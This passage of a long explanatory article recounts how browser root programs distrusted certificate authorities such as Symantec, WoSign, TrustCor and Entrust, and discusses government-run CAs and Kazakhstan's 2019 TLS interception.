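acmeprotocol.dev's *CT (Certificate Transparency)*, a guide for website operators, replies that a machine which is safe only while its name is secret was never safe. That is a good answer about the test server, since attackers have other ways to find names. It does nothing for the company planning the merger, which wants confidentiality for its own sake.

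Domain owners can limit what the logs reveal. A wildcard certificate, for *.example.com, covers all the names directly under a domain without listing them, but if the machines share one private key, anyone who steals it can impersonate all of them. Administrators can also exempt internal sites from the CT checks in Chrome and Firefox, but this no longer keeps the names private if CAs must now log every certificate. A private CA is more reliable, and Firefox accepts its certificates without timestamps, but the organisation must install that CA's root on every device that needs to connect.

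## The removal of Symantec

Comodo reported its own breach in 2011 and kept its place on the vendors' lists. The Symantec case, which ran from 2015 to 2018, showed how the vendors would treat a large CA that was less forthcoming. Symantec and companies it had authorised had issued certificates without proper checks for years. No intruder was involved, but Google lost confidence in Symantec's explanations.

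### A third of the web's certificates

Symantec, a security-software company, became one of the largest certificate authorities in 2010 by buying VeriSign's authentication business, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google threatens action over Symantec-issued certificates following botched investigation* (2015). Its other brands included Thawte, GeoTrust, Equifax and RapidSSL.

Google said that Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015 and that the share had fallen since. They accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks, a measure that gives more weight to busy sites. PayPal and Bank of America used them, and the certificates on Google's sites led back to Symantec's GeoTrust root.

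If browsers had removed Symantec overnight, website owners would have had to rush to find replacements, and users would have seen so many warnings that they learned to ignore them. If only one browser had acted, its users would probably have blamed the browser. Symantec had also bought some of the oldest CAs, whose roots were on more devices than almost any others, so sites that served old devices could not easily switch. One participant in the later debate called this the "too big to fail" argument. It is a good reason to give people time to switch, but it justifies leaving the CA alone only if no amount of notice would be enough.

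### The test certificates of 2015

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com during an internal test, without Google's permission. Google found it in the Certificate Transparency logs, where Chrome already required extended-validation certificates to appear (*Improved Digital Certificate Security*, 2015). The precertificate was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think users were in danger.

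Symantec reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, covering five organisations. Google then found several more in a few minutes by searching the Certificate Transparency logs. On 12 October, after another audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

The certificates for unregistered domains, the largest of these numbers, are the least alarming because such domains have no visitors to deceive, and the Baseline Requirements had allowed test certificates for them until April 2014. The certificates for other people's domains were more serious. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the testing practice to 2009 and reports that some quality-assurance staff could order certificates that nobody reviewed. Symantec dismissed three employees.

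Google was also troubled that Symantec could not measure the problem even after an audit. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2015) required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, nearly two years before Google required this of all CAs. Google also demanded an outside audit, partly to test Symantec's claim that the testing tool had never exposed private keys to employees.

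### Partners that issued in Symantec's name

On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's mailing list drew attention to more questionable certificates, issued by the Korean company CrossCert. Symantec let four partners, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, check applicants and issue certificates under its intermediates. Nothing in a certificate showed that a partner had issued it. In *Symantec Response T*, Symantec's Medin (2017) defended the partner program as a way to serve markets where customers needed a CA that spoke their language and had a local presence.

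CrossCert's employees had overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Some certificates named domains that neither company controlled. CrossCert had also narrowed its audit to save money, so the audit didn't cover every root it could issue certificates from.

The other partners had problems too. At Certsuperior, inadequately trained staff issued certificates, and people without clearance had access to the system. Certisur had no audit against the Baseline Requirements. Three of the four partners had issued extended-validation certificates without the required audit.

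Symantec argued that the partners' audits should have been enough supervision and that its auditor had let it down. Mozilla rejected this because several audits were visibly of the wrong kind or scope, and Symantec hadn't noticed.

Symantec's 2015 audits disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody was reviewing the system logs as required. Mozilla received the audits but did not object at the time, and it later conceded that it could not reasonably punish Symantec for those findings alone.

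### 127 certificates or 30,000

The first count of mis-issued certificates in the CrossCert case was 127. By March 2017, Google was referring to at least 30,000. Silicon UK's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate ‘Failures’* quotes Symantec's reply that only 127 had been "identified as mis-issued" and that they "resulted in no consumer harm". Symantec called Google's statements exaggerated and misleading, and complained that Google had singled it out when every major CA had made similar mistakes.

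The two figures appear to measure different things. CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates and the other partners more than 20,000, so Google's number matches the total the partners had issued. Many of these certificates may have been accurate. Google was imprecise, at best, to describe them all as an expanding set of mis-issued certificates.

Symantec's low figure was not reassuring, because it covered only certificates in which someone had already found a fault. Symantec promised to recheck all of CrossCert's certificates, but for the other partners it would first look for faults in the partners' own records, which might be unreliable. There were no known victims, but a CA must revoke every certificate it has issued improperly, whether or not anyone is harmed, and Symantec did not do so.

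### Google's first plan

In March 2017, Google posted a proposed punishment for Symantec on blink-dev, a public mailing list for Chrome's developers. It had not used this process for certificate authorities before, and said it wanted more transparency and public participation.

Under the plan, Chrome would immediately stop giving Symantec's extended-validation certificates their special display in the address bar, for at least a year. New Symantec certificates could last at most nine months. Chrome would also reject existing certificates whose validity period exceeded a limit, which would fall in stages from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64.

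Site owners struggled to work out when their certificates would fail. The announcement applied the age limit to a certificate's full lifetime, while a document linked in the discussion applied it to the time since issue. Chrome 61, due in September 2017, had a limit of 21 months. A two-year certificate issued that January would fail under the announcement because its lifetime was 24 months, but pass under the document because it would be only eight months old. Andrew Ayer, a participant in the discussion, pointed out the discrepancy, and Google replied that the document should count as the proposal.

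Another participant observed that the plan was gradual for Google, but an individual owner's site would work one day and break the next. He suggested starting with milder warnings. Google's Ryan Sleevi replied that his team had considered this, but that browsers would then keep sending private information, such as cookies, over suspect connections.

Angrier critics accused Google of punishing Symantec through its customers. One wanted Google to make Symantec repeat its checks under audit, without breaking any sites. Another asked for the error figures of other CAs. Two months earlier, *Test Certificates* (Jeremy, 2017), a post to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, had given an incomplete count of 663 certificates labelled as tests, from several CAs. Test certificates were evidently common, but the label doesn't show that a CA lacked permission to use the domain.

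In a Let's Encrypt forum thread opened by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one user joked about wearing a tin-foil hat and asked whether Google's motive was to help its own CA. Another thought Symantec's rule violations were a more likely explanation.

### The compromise

Symantec closed its partner program for website certificates and argued that revoking every certificate the partners had issued would be disproportionate. In April, Mozilla gave Symantec time to propose a full remedy, as it had done for another certificate authority, WoSign (Markham, 2017). Google considered Symantec's early offers inadequate because they relied partly on information already known to be faulty.

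Chrome's staff met Symantec on 12 May. A week later, Google published a different plan, which Markham (2017) forwarded to Mozilla's list in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*. Google had dropped the nine-month limit and the loss of extended-validation status. Instead, Symantec would build a new system, and until vendors accepted it, an independent CA would check applicants and issue certificates on Symantec's behalf. Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when the logging requirement took effect. It would keep accepting logged certificates issued later, because outsiders had a reasonable chance of detecting false ones.

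Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla supported the new system but objected to using outside issuers. Symantec's partners worried her most, so she thought Symantec's own staff should do the checking and be audited. Her objection was reasonable, but the new issuer would have more to lose than CrossCert had, because it had to be an established CA with its own roots, and Google would treat any mistake in its work for Symantec as a mistake under those roots.

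Symantec welcomed the revised plan as less disruptive. In July, Medin (2017) reported in *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* on Symantec's search for a CA to do the work. Google then published the final dates, which gave Symantec until 1 December instead of 8 August to hand over issuance. Google also postponed by three months the rejection of the last certificates from before June 2016. But the final plan was harsher on newer certificates, which Google had intended in May to keep accepting. Chrome would now reject those too, in October 2018.

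Mozilla could have acted sooner than Google, but Markham explained that an earlier date would make Mozilla the first to risk breaking websites. He said Mozilla would adopt Google's dates unless it decided otherwise by 31 July, and it adopted them.

Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec chose DigiCert to issue its certificates, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of building a new system. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome then withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages.

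| Date | What happened | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Google required Symantec to log its certificates from June 2016 | Google, for Chrome |
| January 2017 | A post on Mozilla's list exposed the CrossCert certificates | Anyone could post evidence |
| March 2017 | Google proposed a nine-month limit | Google, after public comment |
| May 2017 | Google proposed an outside issuer | Google, in talks with Symantec and Mozilla |
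| July 2017 | Google set the final dates | Google for Chrome; Mozilla could choose its own for Firefox |
| Summer 2017 | Symantec chose DigiCert and agreed to sell | Symantec, if the issuer met Google's conditions |
| 1 December 2017 | Deadline for DigiCert to take over issuance; Chrome 65 later rejected anything newer from the old system | Google set the deadline; DigiCert ran the new system |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejected certificates issued before June 2016; Firefox 60 was due to follow in May | Google and Mozilla |
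| October 2018 | Date set for Chrome 70 to reject the rest; Mozilla planned the same for Firefox 63 | Google and Mozilla |

Apple and Microsoft could also choose whether to remove Symantec. Google said in March 2017 that it could not easily predict the effect on Safari and Edge users, because neither company announced such decisions in advance.

### Who had to replace the certificates

Google began the phase-out without a direct measure of the sites at risk, because Chrome did not record how often its users relied on each CA. Google believed the 42% figure from Firefox greatly overstated the impact, since many busy sites replaced their certificates automatically or used short-lived ones. Neither that figure nor Symantec's market share in 2015 can show how many sites were still exposed as each deadline approached. Some evidently remained exposed on 4 April 2018, two weeks before Chrome 66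 was due for general release, because Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) still explained how owners could check whether their sites would break.

Symantec, whose failures had made the replacements necessary, sold its certificate business, and website owners had to replace the certificates. An owner who obtained a replacement from Symantec's old system before December 2017 met the first deadline but had to replace the certificate again before Chrome 70. Even if the new certificate was free, someone had to find every server that used the old one and install the replacement.

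### Whether the enforcement was fair

Much of the evidence against Symantec in 2015 came from the logs. Mozilla, which does not compete with Symantec for customers, also made its own list of 17 alleged failures, so the case did not depend on Google's word. Mozilla published Symantec's answers beside the allegations and struck out two for lack of evidence. It noted where others had made the same mistake. IdenTrust, for example, had signed certificates that made browsers trust a large American government network. Many of Symantec's faults had parallels elsewhere, but their number and duration made them much harder to excuse.

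Symantec got more time than DigiNotar because of its size. Browsers removed DigiNotar within days of its exposure, though that case was more urgent because attackers were already using its certificates. Chrome's final cut-off for Symantec came 19 months after Google's first proposal. The delay mainly protected Symantec's customers, and it did not prevent the removal of Symantec's roots.

The exemptions raise more doubt about Google's impartiality. Chrome continued to accept certificates from a few audited intermediates that other organisations ran independently under Symantec's roots. Symantec stated that by April 2017 the only customers still running such intermediates were Google and Apple, so Google benefited from an exemption it had written. There was a good reason for the exemption, since CrossCert and the other partners had no part in running these intermediates, and Mozilla made a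 similar one.

The theory that Google acted to help its own CA is weaker. Symantec's customers could move to any CA that Chrome trusted, and DigiCert acquired the business. Google's power is more apparent in the choice of penalty. Between March and July 2017, Google proposed three different penalties for largely the same conduct. The Baseline Requirements were enough to show that Symantec had broken the rules, but they did not specify how long its certificates should remain acceptable. Symantec had to negotiate that with Google because its customers needed certificates that worked in Chrome.

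## WoSign, TrustCor and Entrust, removed for concealment or poor compliance

Root programs removed DigiNotar after attackers used its certificates against people, but they have also removed CAs when they could not identify any victims. WoSign, a Chinese CA, misled browser vendors in 2016 about when it had issued certificates and about its purchase of a competitor. TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, failed in 2022 to explain its links to a company that distributed spyware. Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, broke minor rules for years and did not keep its promises to improve. In 2024, Google decided to reject its new certificates.

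The browser vendors were judging each company's honesty and competence more than any one certificate. Judging companies this way lets vendors act before anyone is hurt, but it can leave a CA unsure how much it can get wrong before they remove it.

### The false dates on WoSign's certificates

In August 2016, the software-hosting site GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) describes the public investigation by Google and Mozilla that followed. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* traces the GitHub certificate to a flaw in WoSign's ordering system, which let customers add any domain to an order after WoSign had finished its checks. WoSign issued the GitHub certificates in June 2015 and revoked them the next day, but it did not look for others, and one for an American university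 was still valid almost a year later.

The investigation then turned to a more serious issue, the backdating of certificates. A CA signs a hash of each certificate, and the old SHA-1 hash function had become too weak for this, so the Baseline Requirements banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Some customers with old equipment still wanted them. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the issue date in each certificate, but the CA writes that date itself and could evade the ban by entering a date in 2015.

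Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* sets out the evidence that WoSign had done this with 62 certificates, all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015:

- WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type by hand on Chinese working days, with a visible lunch break. The times on the 62 were scattered across all 24 hours.
- Six of them contained Certificate Transparency timestamps from 10 to 28 days after the stated date. Among the 898 certificates with such timestamps that WoSign had ever issued under extended validation, no other gap exceeded 51 hours.
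- A researcher had obtained two of them in July 2016 by altering a request to an automated service run by StartCom, another CA.

This proved that WoSign had misdated eight certificates, and Mozilla inferred from the pattern that it had misdated the other 54. Three of the six timestamps were from 31 December, so those three certificates were misdated but did not break the ban.

In its final incident report, in September, WoSign blamed delays and a software bug for the six, conceded the researcher's two and insisted that the rest were genuine orders from 2015. By November it had admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body for CAs.

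WoSign (2016) pointed out that several of the lesser issues listed broke no rule. Mozilla agreed about 1,132 SHA-1 certificates from early 2015, because the Baseline Requirements only advised against their late expiry dates.

### The undisclosed purchase of StartCom

CAs may be bought and sold, but Mozilla requires them to disclose a change of owner. Otherwise, a company that Mozilla had never examined could acquire the power to issue certificates for any website. Mozilla's Gerv Markham wrote that the rule is meant to maintain public trust through transparency.

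WoSign acquired all of StartCom, an Israeli CA, on 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. A lawyer checked the Israeli documents for Mozilla. WoSign first said the purchase was unfinished, then called it an "equity investment" and said the two CAs operated independently.

StartCom's certificates suggested otherwise. In December 2015 its website closed for an upgrade. After that, the first digit of its certificates' serial numbers was always between 1 and 6, as in WoSign's. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

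A certificate for Tyro, an Australian payment company, connected the two charges. One of Tyro's SHA-1 certificates expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a StartCom certificate for its domain appeared in the public logs. It used SHA-1 and was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed. Mozilla thought it more plausible that StartCom had backdated the certificate than that Tyro had ordered it six months early, during the shutdown, from a CA it had never used. Browser vendors had already agreed to a public exception for Worldpay, another payment company that needed SHA-1 certificates. If Mozilla was right, Tyro got its certificate without the scrutiny that Worldpay had accepted.

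At a meeting that October, WoSign agreed that it should have been more forthcoming about the purchase, as Markham (2016) reported.

### A cut-off based on dates WoSign could falsify

In *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, Kathleen Wilson (2016) wrote that WoSign had "lost my confidence in their ability and intention to follow Mozilla's policies". Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either CA dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems.

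Older certificates kept working in Firefox for the time being. This approach, date-based distrust, stops a CA from selling new certificates but gives existing customers time to move. Wilson's draft had mentioned both 1 October and 21 October. Markham favoured the later date so that recent customers' certificates wouldn't soon stop working. One participant in the discussion had a StartCom certificate dated 4 October.

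Firefox would check the kind of date that WoSign had just falsified, so Mozilla threatened to remove all the roots immediately and permanently if anyone found more backdating. Google was stricter. Chrome accepted an older certificate only if it met Chrome's logging rules or belonged to a known customer on a list, and Whalley warned that some customers' certificates might stop working. Microsoft (2017) set its cut-off at 26 September 2017, eleven months after Mozilla's.

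WoSign could apply again from June 2017, with new roots, new audits and a security review of its systems. StartCom could apply sooner if it proved that WoSign controlled neither its staff nor its code. Mozilla had first proposed a minimum wait of one year for both. *WoSign and StartCom* (Markham, 2016) opened a discussion in which Stefan Paletta asked what the waiting period added if the new audits were good enough, and whether it was a punishment. Erwann Abalea replied that auditors can only examine the past, so an immediate audit would find the same bad record.

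### The public questioning of TrustCor

WoSign had broken written rules, whereas the case against TrustCor began with its corporate connections. On 8 November 2022, Joel Reardon, a privacy researcher at the University of Calgary, posted *concerns about Trustcor* (Reardon, 2022) to Mozilla's mailing list, describing what he and his colleagues had learned while studying spyware.

The spyware was a software development kit (SDK), code that programmers add to their apps. It came from Measurement Systems. That company and TrustCor were registered in Panama a month apart and had the same corporate officers. A third company, Vostrom Holdings, had registered internet domains for both. Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, which sold interception equipment to governments. Reardon also doubted that MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email service, kept messages secret from TrustCor. He stressed that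 he had found no false certificate and no evidence that TrustCor had done anything wrong as a CA.

His colleague Serge Egelman added that a test version of the MsgSafe app contained the spyware SDK. The SDK's code was readable in that version but disguised in every other app they had examined, which suggested that MsgSafe had a closer connection to the SDK's source.

Kathleen Wilson replied for Mozilla about two hours after Reardon's post. She gave TrustCor until 22 November to explain its ownership, its relationship with the other companies and how the SDK had got into its app. She said TrustCor would keep its place if its answers satisfied Mozilla. If the concerns were justified but nobody had misused certificates, Mozilla would reject new certificates and let existing ones expire. If there was evidence of misuse or backdating, Mozilla would remove TrustCor faster.

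Rachel McPherson, a TrustCor executive, answered the researchers within the hour. She said that TrustCor and the other companies "for certain" had no officers in common. She suggested that somebody had set up American companies with similar names, perhaps to harm TrustCor, and proposed continuing the conversation in private.

Google and Apple then raised their own questions. Google's Ryan Dickson noted that TrustCor's auditor had no other publicly trusted CA as a client. He also noted that the auditor's reports placed TrustCor's operations in Toronto, while TrustCor's own documents placed its data centres in Phoenix. Apple's Clint Wilson reported that TrustCor's Ontario address appeared to be a row of shops, including a UPS Store. Dickson had also checked TrustCor's website certificates and found no clear violations.

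On 18 November, McPherson sent a long reply. She wrote that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had in fact shared a group of investors until 2021, but that TrustCor's staff had only just learned of this. She said ownership was passing to TrustCor's employees and an agreement kept investors away from the CA's operations. According to her, a founder's death had delayed the legal work, and TrustCor would share the public records once it was finished. She also said the SDK had been only in a test app abandoned years earlier, and she would not speculate about whether an outside developer had added it for money.

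| | The state of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Shown or admitted | The SDK was in TrustCor's test app. TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared investors until 2021. TrustCor no longer had an office in Ontario. |
| Inferred | That people in the surveillance business could influence the CA, and that someone working for TrustCor had close access to the SDK's authors. |
| Left unanswered | Who owned TrustCor in November 2022, with documents to prove it, and who had put the SDK in the app. |
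| Not found | Any false or malicious certificate. |

Mozilla decided to end its trust in TrustCor from 30 November. It said the company had not answered its most pressing concerns, according to Maruccia's *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor certificates due to suspicions over covert spyware*. Microsoft had chosen 1 November, a week before Reardon's post, and McPherson made that date public.

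TrustCor could not have disproved every suspicion, but it could have documented who owned it, which was the central question. McPherson also first said there was no connection, then within ten days said there was a shared group of investors. The evidence supports the judgement that outsiders could not tell who controlled a company able to issue certificates for any website, but it falls well short of showing that TrustCor was a front for surveillance.

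Removing TrustCor also did little harm, because most of its website certificates went to customers of a single company that gives stable names to home devices whose internet addresses keep changing. McPherson argued that the rest of the market had neglected these users. Serving them was a real benefit, but a small one compared with a risk to everyone who uses Firefox.

### How small failures added up at Entrust

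Entrust's problems were public and mostly routine. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) dates its persistent difficulties to 2020. Google looked back six years and found a "pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and no measurable progress, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*.

A harmless mistake can become serious if a CA doesn't revoke the affected certificates on time. If a CA issues certificates that don't match its own published practices, no attacker gains anything, but the certificates are mis-issued, and the rules require the CA to revoke them within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Customers dislike replacing certificates at short notice, so the CA is tempted to leave them in place, which is a second violation. If it files a report, promises to do better and then does the same again, the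 root program learns that the CA puts its customers' convenience above the deadline and that its promises are unreliable. In one incident, Entrust failed to revoke extended-validation certificates it had issued before updating its practice statement.

Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events behind Google's decision had "no security implications" and that their certificates were secure, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. He may have been right about every recorded incident. But Google was also judging how Entrust would handle the next one, and a CA that takes weeks to withdraw harmless certificates gives little assurance that it could withdraw dangerous ones in a day.

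A CA that fails to revoke certificates on time is not always removed. Root programs can more easily forgive a CA that fixes the cause of a failure than one that apologises and repeats it. Let's Encrypt once missed the deadline to revoke certificates it had issued with the wrong lifetime. The incident led to ACME Renewal Information, which lets a CA tell its customers' servers to replace their certificates early.

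Google announced the decision on 27 June 2024. It first planned to start blocking on 1 November, then moved the date to 12 November to match a Chrome release. Because Chrome would rely on log timestamps instead of the CA's own dates, Google did not need to threaten the CA as Mozilla had threatened WoSign.

A website could keep using a certificate issued before the cut-off until it expired. At the time, certificates could last up to 398 days, so one issued on 11 November 2024 might have worked until mid-December 2025. Google pointed out that buying a new Entrust certificate just before the deadline would only postpone the move to another CA. Administrators could test their sites in advance with a Chrome setting that simulated the block, and companies could choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own computers.

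Apple set its cut-off at 15 November and Mozilla at 30 November. Entrust still suffered severe harm, but its customers had months to change suppliers, and far fewer faced a sudden failure than if Chrome had rejected every Entrust certificate at once.

### Whether similar records get similar treatment

In May 2025, Google announced the same penalty for Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Chrome would reject certificates from either CA with log timestamps after 31 July. Google again cited compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, so its reasons and remedy were consistent with the earlier case. To fully assess Google's consistency, one would also have to examine the CAs it continued to trust despite poor records.

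*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, reviewed more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's Bugzilla, and classified 379 confirmed incidents up to February 2019. DigiCert's roots accounted for the most, followed by Comodo's and Symantec's. The ten root CAs with the most incidents had almost as many as the other 67 combined.

By then the major root programs had removed Symantec, StartCom and WoSign but had kept DigiCert and Comodo. StartCom and WoSign were among the four CAs with the most incidents of their own. The number of incidents therefore does not predict removal very well.

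The number of incident reports is a poor measure of a CA's guilt. One Bugzilla report may concern a single certificate or thousands, large CAs have more opportunities to make mistakes, and the count for a root includes the failures of other companies that issue under it. A CA that reports its own errors can also look worse than one that hides them, though Serrano and colleagues treat self-reporting as a healthy sign. If vendors removed CAs for exceeding a fixed number of incidents, they would encourage CAs to hide their errors. Vendors therefore have good reason to judge how a CA responds, but outsiders find those judgments harder to check.

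### Is "loss of confidence" a fair standard?

The Baseline Requirements specify how many hours a CA has to revoke a certificate, but no published rule sets how many late revocations will end its business. Root programs reserve the right to remove CAs at their own discretion, and years of tolerance may suggest that a certain level of failure is acceptable.

*Why We Trust WebPKI Root Certificate Authorities*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, defends this discretion by comparing each root program to a supreme court justice who interprets norms and sets precedents. Legislatures write some precise rules and some open standards, and courts decide what the standards require. Courts do apply standards, such as reasonable care, that nobody can reduce to a list. But a root program also writes the rules and investigates the certificate authorities it judges, and a judge usually does neither. The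 post adds that users choose the judges by choosing a browser, which is unconvincing when so few users know that root programs exist.

The objection matters more in some cases than in others. WoSign has the weakest claim to surprise. The SHA-1 ban and the duty to disclose a change of owner were in writing, and any company should expect to lose trust if it misleads the people investigating it. Entrust knew the revocation deadlines and had written its own promises. It could not have known exactly when Google would decide to remove it, but it had years to improve.

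Of the three CAs, TrustCor has the strongest grounds for complaint. Mozilla circulated its list of warning signs about applicants' ownership and conduct only in January 2023, after the TrustCor decision, and it had no rule that a CA could be removed because of who its past investors were. Wilson did, however, give the company two weeks' notice of what Mozilla wanted to know and of the possible outcomes.

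The reply to the objection is that proof of harm usually comes too late. People may never learn that an attacker intercepted their traffic, and DigiNotar's victims were exposed for weeks. *Safeguarding Internet Trust*, also from Unmitigated Risk, calculates an average of one major removal every 1.23 years and argues that CAs have weak incentives to be careful because the harm from their failures falls on users. CAs also choose and pay their own auditors, so a clean audit offers limited reassurance.

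This is a strong argument for acting without proof of harm, but not for acting without stated reasons or a chance to reply. Mozilla let both WoSign and TrustCor respond publicly and correct mistakes, and it withdrew or reduced some of the charges against WoSign. A vendor could make its standard more predictable without setting a number of incidents that triggers removal. For example, it could formally warn a CA that it is close to removal and state what it must do and by when.

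### Penalties short of removal

Milder penalties would also give a CA notice. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, a blog post by a former CA engineer, complains that CAs often miss revocation deadlines and face no consequence beyond having to file another report. It proposes three restrictions, which a root program would lift once the CA had improved:

- **Shorter certificates.** A CA that can't revoke on time would have to issue certificates that expire sooner. The maximum could fall from 398 days to 180, 90, 30 and finally 10.
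- **No extended validation.** A CA that handles incidents with these certificates badly would lose the right to issue them.
- **Fewer domains.** A CA could lose the power to sign for names under .com, .net and .org, or a national CA could be confined to its own country's domain.

The first proposal, shorter certificate lifetimes, fits the offence best. If a CA won't withdraw a bad certificate, an early expiry date limits how long the certificate can do damage. Shorter lifetimes also put pressure on the CA before its customers have to leave. Google briefly proposed them for Symantec too. However, they also penalise customers who haven't automated certificate replacement, because those customers must do the work by hand more often.

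None of the three would do much about dishonesty. A CA that wanted to help an eavesdropper could do so with a ten-day certificate, and shorter lifetimes would not have revealed who owned TrustCor. Limiting a CA to certain domains would protect everyone else, but users of those domains would still depend on a CA that the vendor considers unfit for the rest of the web. WoSign itself proposed such a limit in 2016, offering to issue only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying that its users in China needed a trustworthy CA as much as its users elsewhere.

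## Government-run and state-linked certificate authorities

Governments run some of the CAs that browsers trust. When Purushothaman and colleagues compared the vendors' lists in 2022, every list included government roots from Hong Kong, Spain, the Netherlands and Turkey, so state ownership alone does not keep a CA out. A state is still an unusually dangerous owner, because it can order the country's telephone companies to route traffic through government equipment.

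### What the programs ask of a government

Mozilla puts a government's CA through the same audits and public discussion as a company's. The country's record on matters such as domestic surveillance and freedom of speech can count against the CA. Microsoft, by contrast, waives the standard audit for governments that promise by contract to issue website certificates only for their own national domains.

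Purushothaman and colleagues note that the certificate standard's domain limits cannot enforce this promise, because they do not apply to self-issued certificates, and roots are typically self-issued. A browser vendor can instead write the limit into its own software. In December 2013, Google discovered that an authority under the French government's root had issued certificates for Google's domains. The French treasury had used them to inspect encrypted traffic on its own network. Google and Mozilla then changed their browsers to accept the root only for French domains. Mozilla also restricts a Turkish government root to Turkish domains.

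### Kazakhstan asks to join Mozilla's list

In November 2015, Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require a "national security certificate" for encrypted traffic to and from other countries. State-owned Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest internet provider, announced that it would comply. It dropped the plan after several organisations sued, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020).

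Around the same time, Kazakhstan's government asked Mozilla to trust its root. The request, *Add Root Certification Authority of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, described a free service for citizens and government systems. The government planned a WebTrust audit for 2016 but had not chosen an auditor.

Mozilla's mailing list was already discussing Kazakhstan. In *Nation State MITM CA's*, Wouters (2016) had asked whether Mozilla should block the country's certificates so that users could not choose to trust them. (MITM stands for "man in the middle", an attacker who sits between a user and a website.) Peter Bowen replied that all CAs should face the same standard, and that the missing audit was enough to stop this one. Kathleen Wilson found this logical, but admitted that she had hoped to avoid spending time on the application.

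Bowen also thought a CA that signed false certificates for interception could not pass an honest audit, because a CA must check that each applicant controls the domain. But he suggested that a state that controls the network could get around this check by altering a website's replies, so that it appeared to control any domain its own CA checked.

Jakob Bohm suggested accepting state CAs only for their own country's domains. Otherwise, he argued, people might have to install the root by hand or change browsers to pay their taxes, and would then have no protection at all. He believed that limiting the Dutch state's root this way would have protected Google's users in Iran from the DigiNotar breach, but DigiNotar also had its own roots, so the limit would not have been enough. Wouters objected that people would still face interception on domestic sites without their consent.

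Wilson closed Kazakhstan's application in 2016 because the CA's owner appeared to have used its certificates to intercept people's traffic. That reason seems to have gone beyond the evidence, since Sundara Raman and colleagues date the first large-scale interception to 2019. The missing audit would have been a safer reason. She allowed Kazakhstan to reopen the request if it passed an audit, but expected the request to face great difficulty in the public discussion.

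The government's second application, *Add Root Certification Authority of the Republic of Kazakhstan (root.gov.kz)*, was filed by seifullina_a. It cited an online survey in which 57.14% supported adding the root and 42.86% did not. Those percentages match a four-to-three split among seven respondents. Mozilla closed this request for the same reason as the first.

### The interception of July 2019

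On 17 July 2019, Kazakh operators began telling customers to install a government root certificate, called Qaznet Trust Network, on every phone and computer. A text message from the operator Tele2 cited the communications law and warned of trouble reaching some sites without the certificate. A wider audience learned of this from a bug report to Mozilla (Böck, 2019, *Kazakhstan intercepts TLS traffic*).

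For a customer who had obeyed, interception worked like this:

1. The browser asked for a site such as Facebook. The opening message of an encrypted connection contained the site's name in readable form.
2. Equipment inside Kazakhtelecom's network recognised the name and fetched the certificate of the server at the other end.
3. The equipment copied the names from that certificate into a false one, with a key of its own, signed under the Qaznet root.
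4. The browser traced the false certificate to the installed root and showed its usual lock icon.
5. The equipment decrypted the traffic, could read it, and passed it on over a second encrypted connection.

Customers who had not installed the root got an error. Most of the affected sites used a security setting that prevents visitors from clicking past the error, so these customers could not reach them.

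Sundara Raman and colleagues wanted to measure the interception without endangering anyone in Kazakhstan. They found that the equipment reacted to traffic in either direction, so from North America they could connect to an ordinary server in Kazakhstan, name Facebook in the opening message, and see whether a Qaznet certificate came back.

The researchers tested 6,736 servers with valid certificates. On 22 July, they found that connections to 459 of the servers (about 7%) were intercepted when made from North America, and connections to 1,598 (24%) when made from a machine inside Kazakhstan. All the affected paths ran through Kazakhtelecom. These percentages measure network paths to servers, not the share of people's browsing that the government could read. The services they contacted did not provide figures on affected users.

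The researchers then tested the 10,000 most popular domains and found 37 that triggered the equipment. Twenty belonged to Google, seven each to Facebook and the Russian company Mail.Ru, and one of the other three to Twitter. None of the 37 ended in .kz, so a root that browsers trusted only for Kazakh domains, as Bohm had proposed, would have been useless for this operation.

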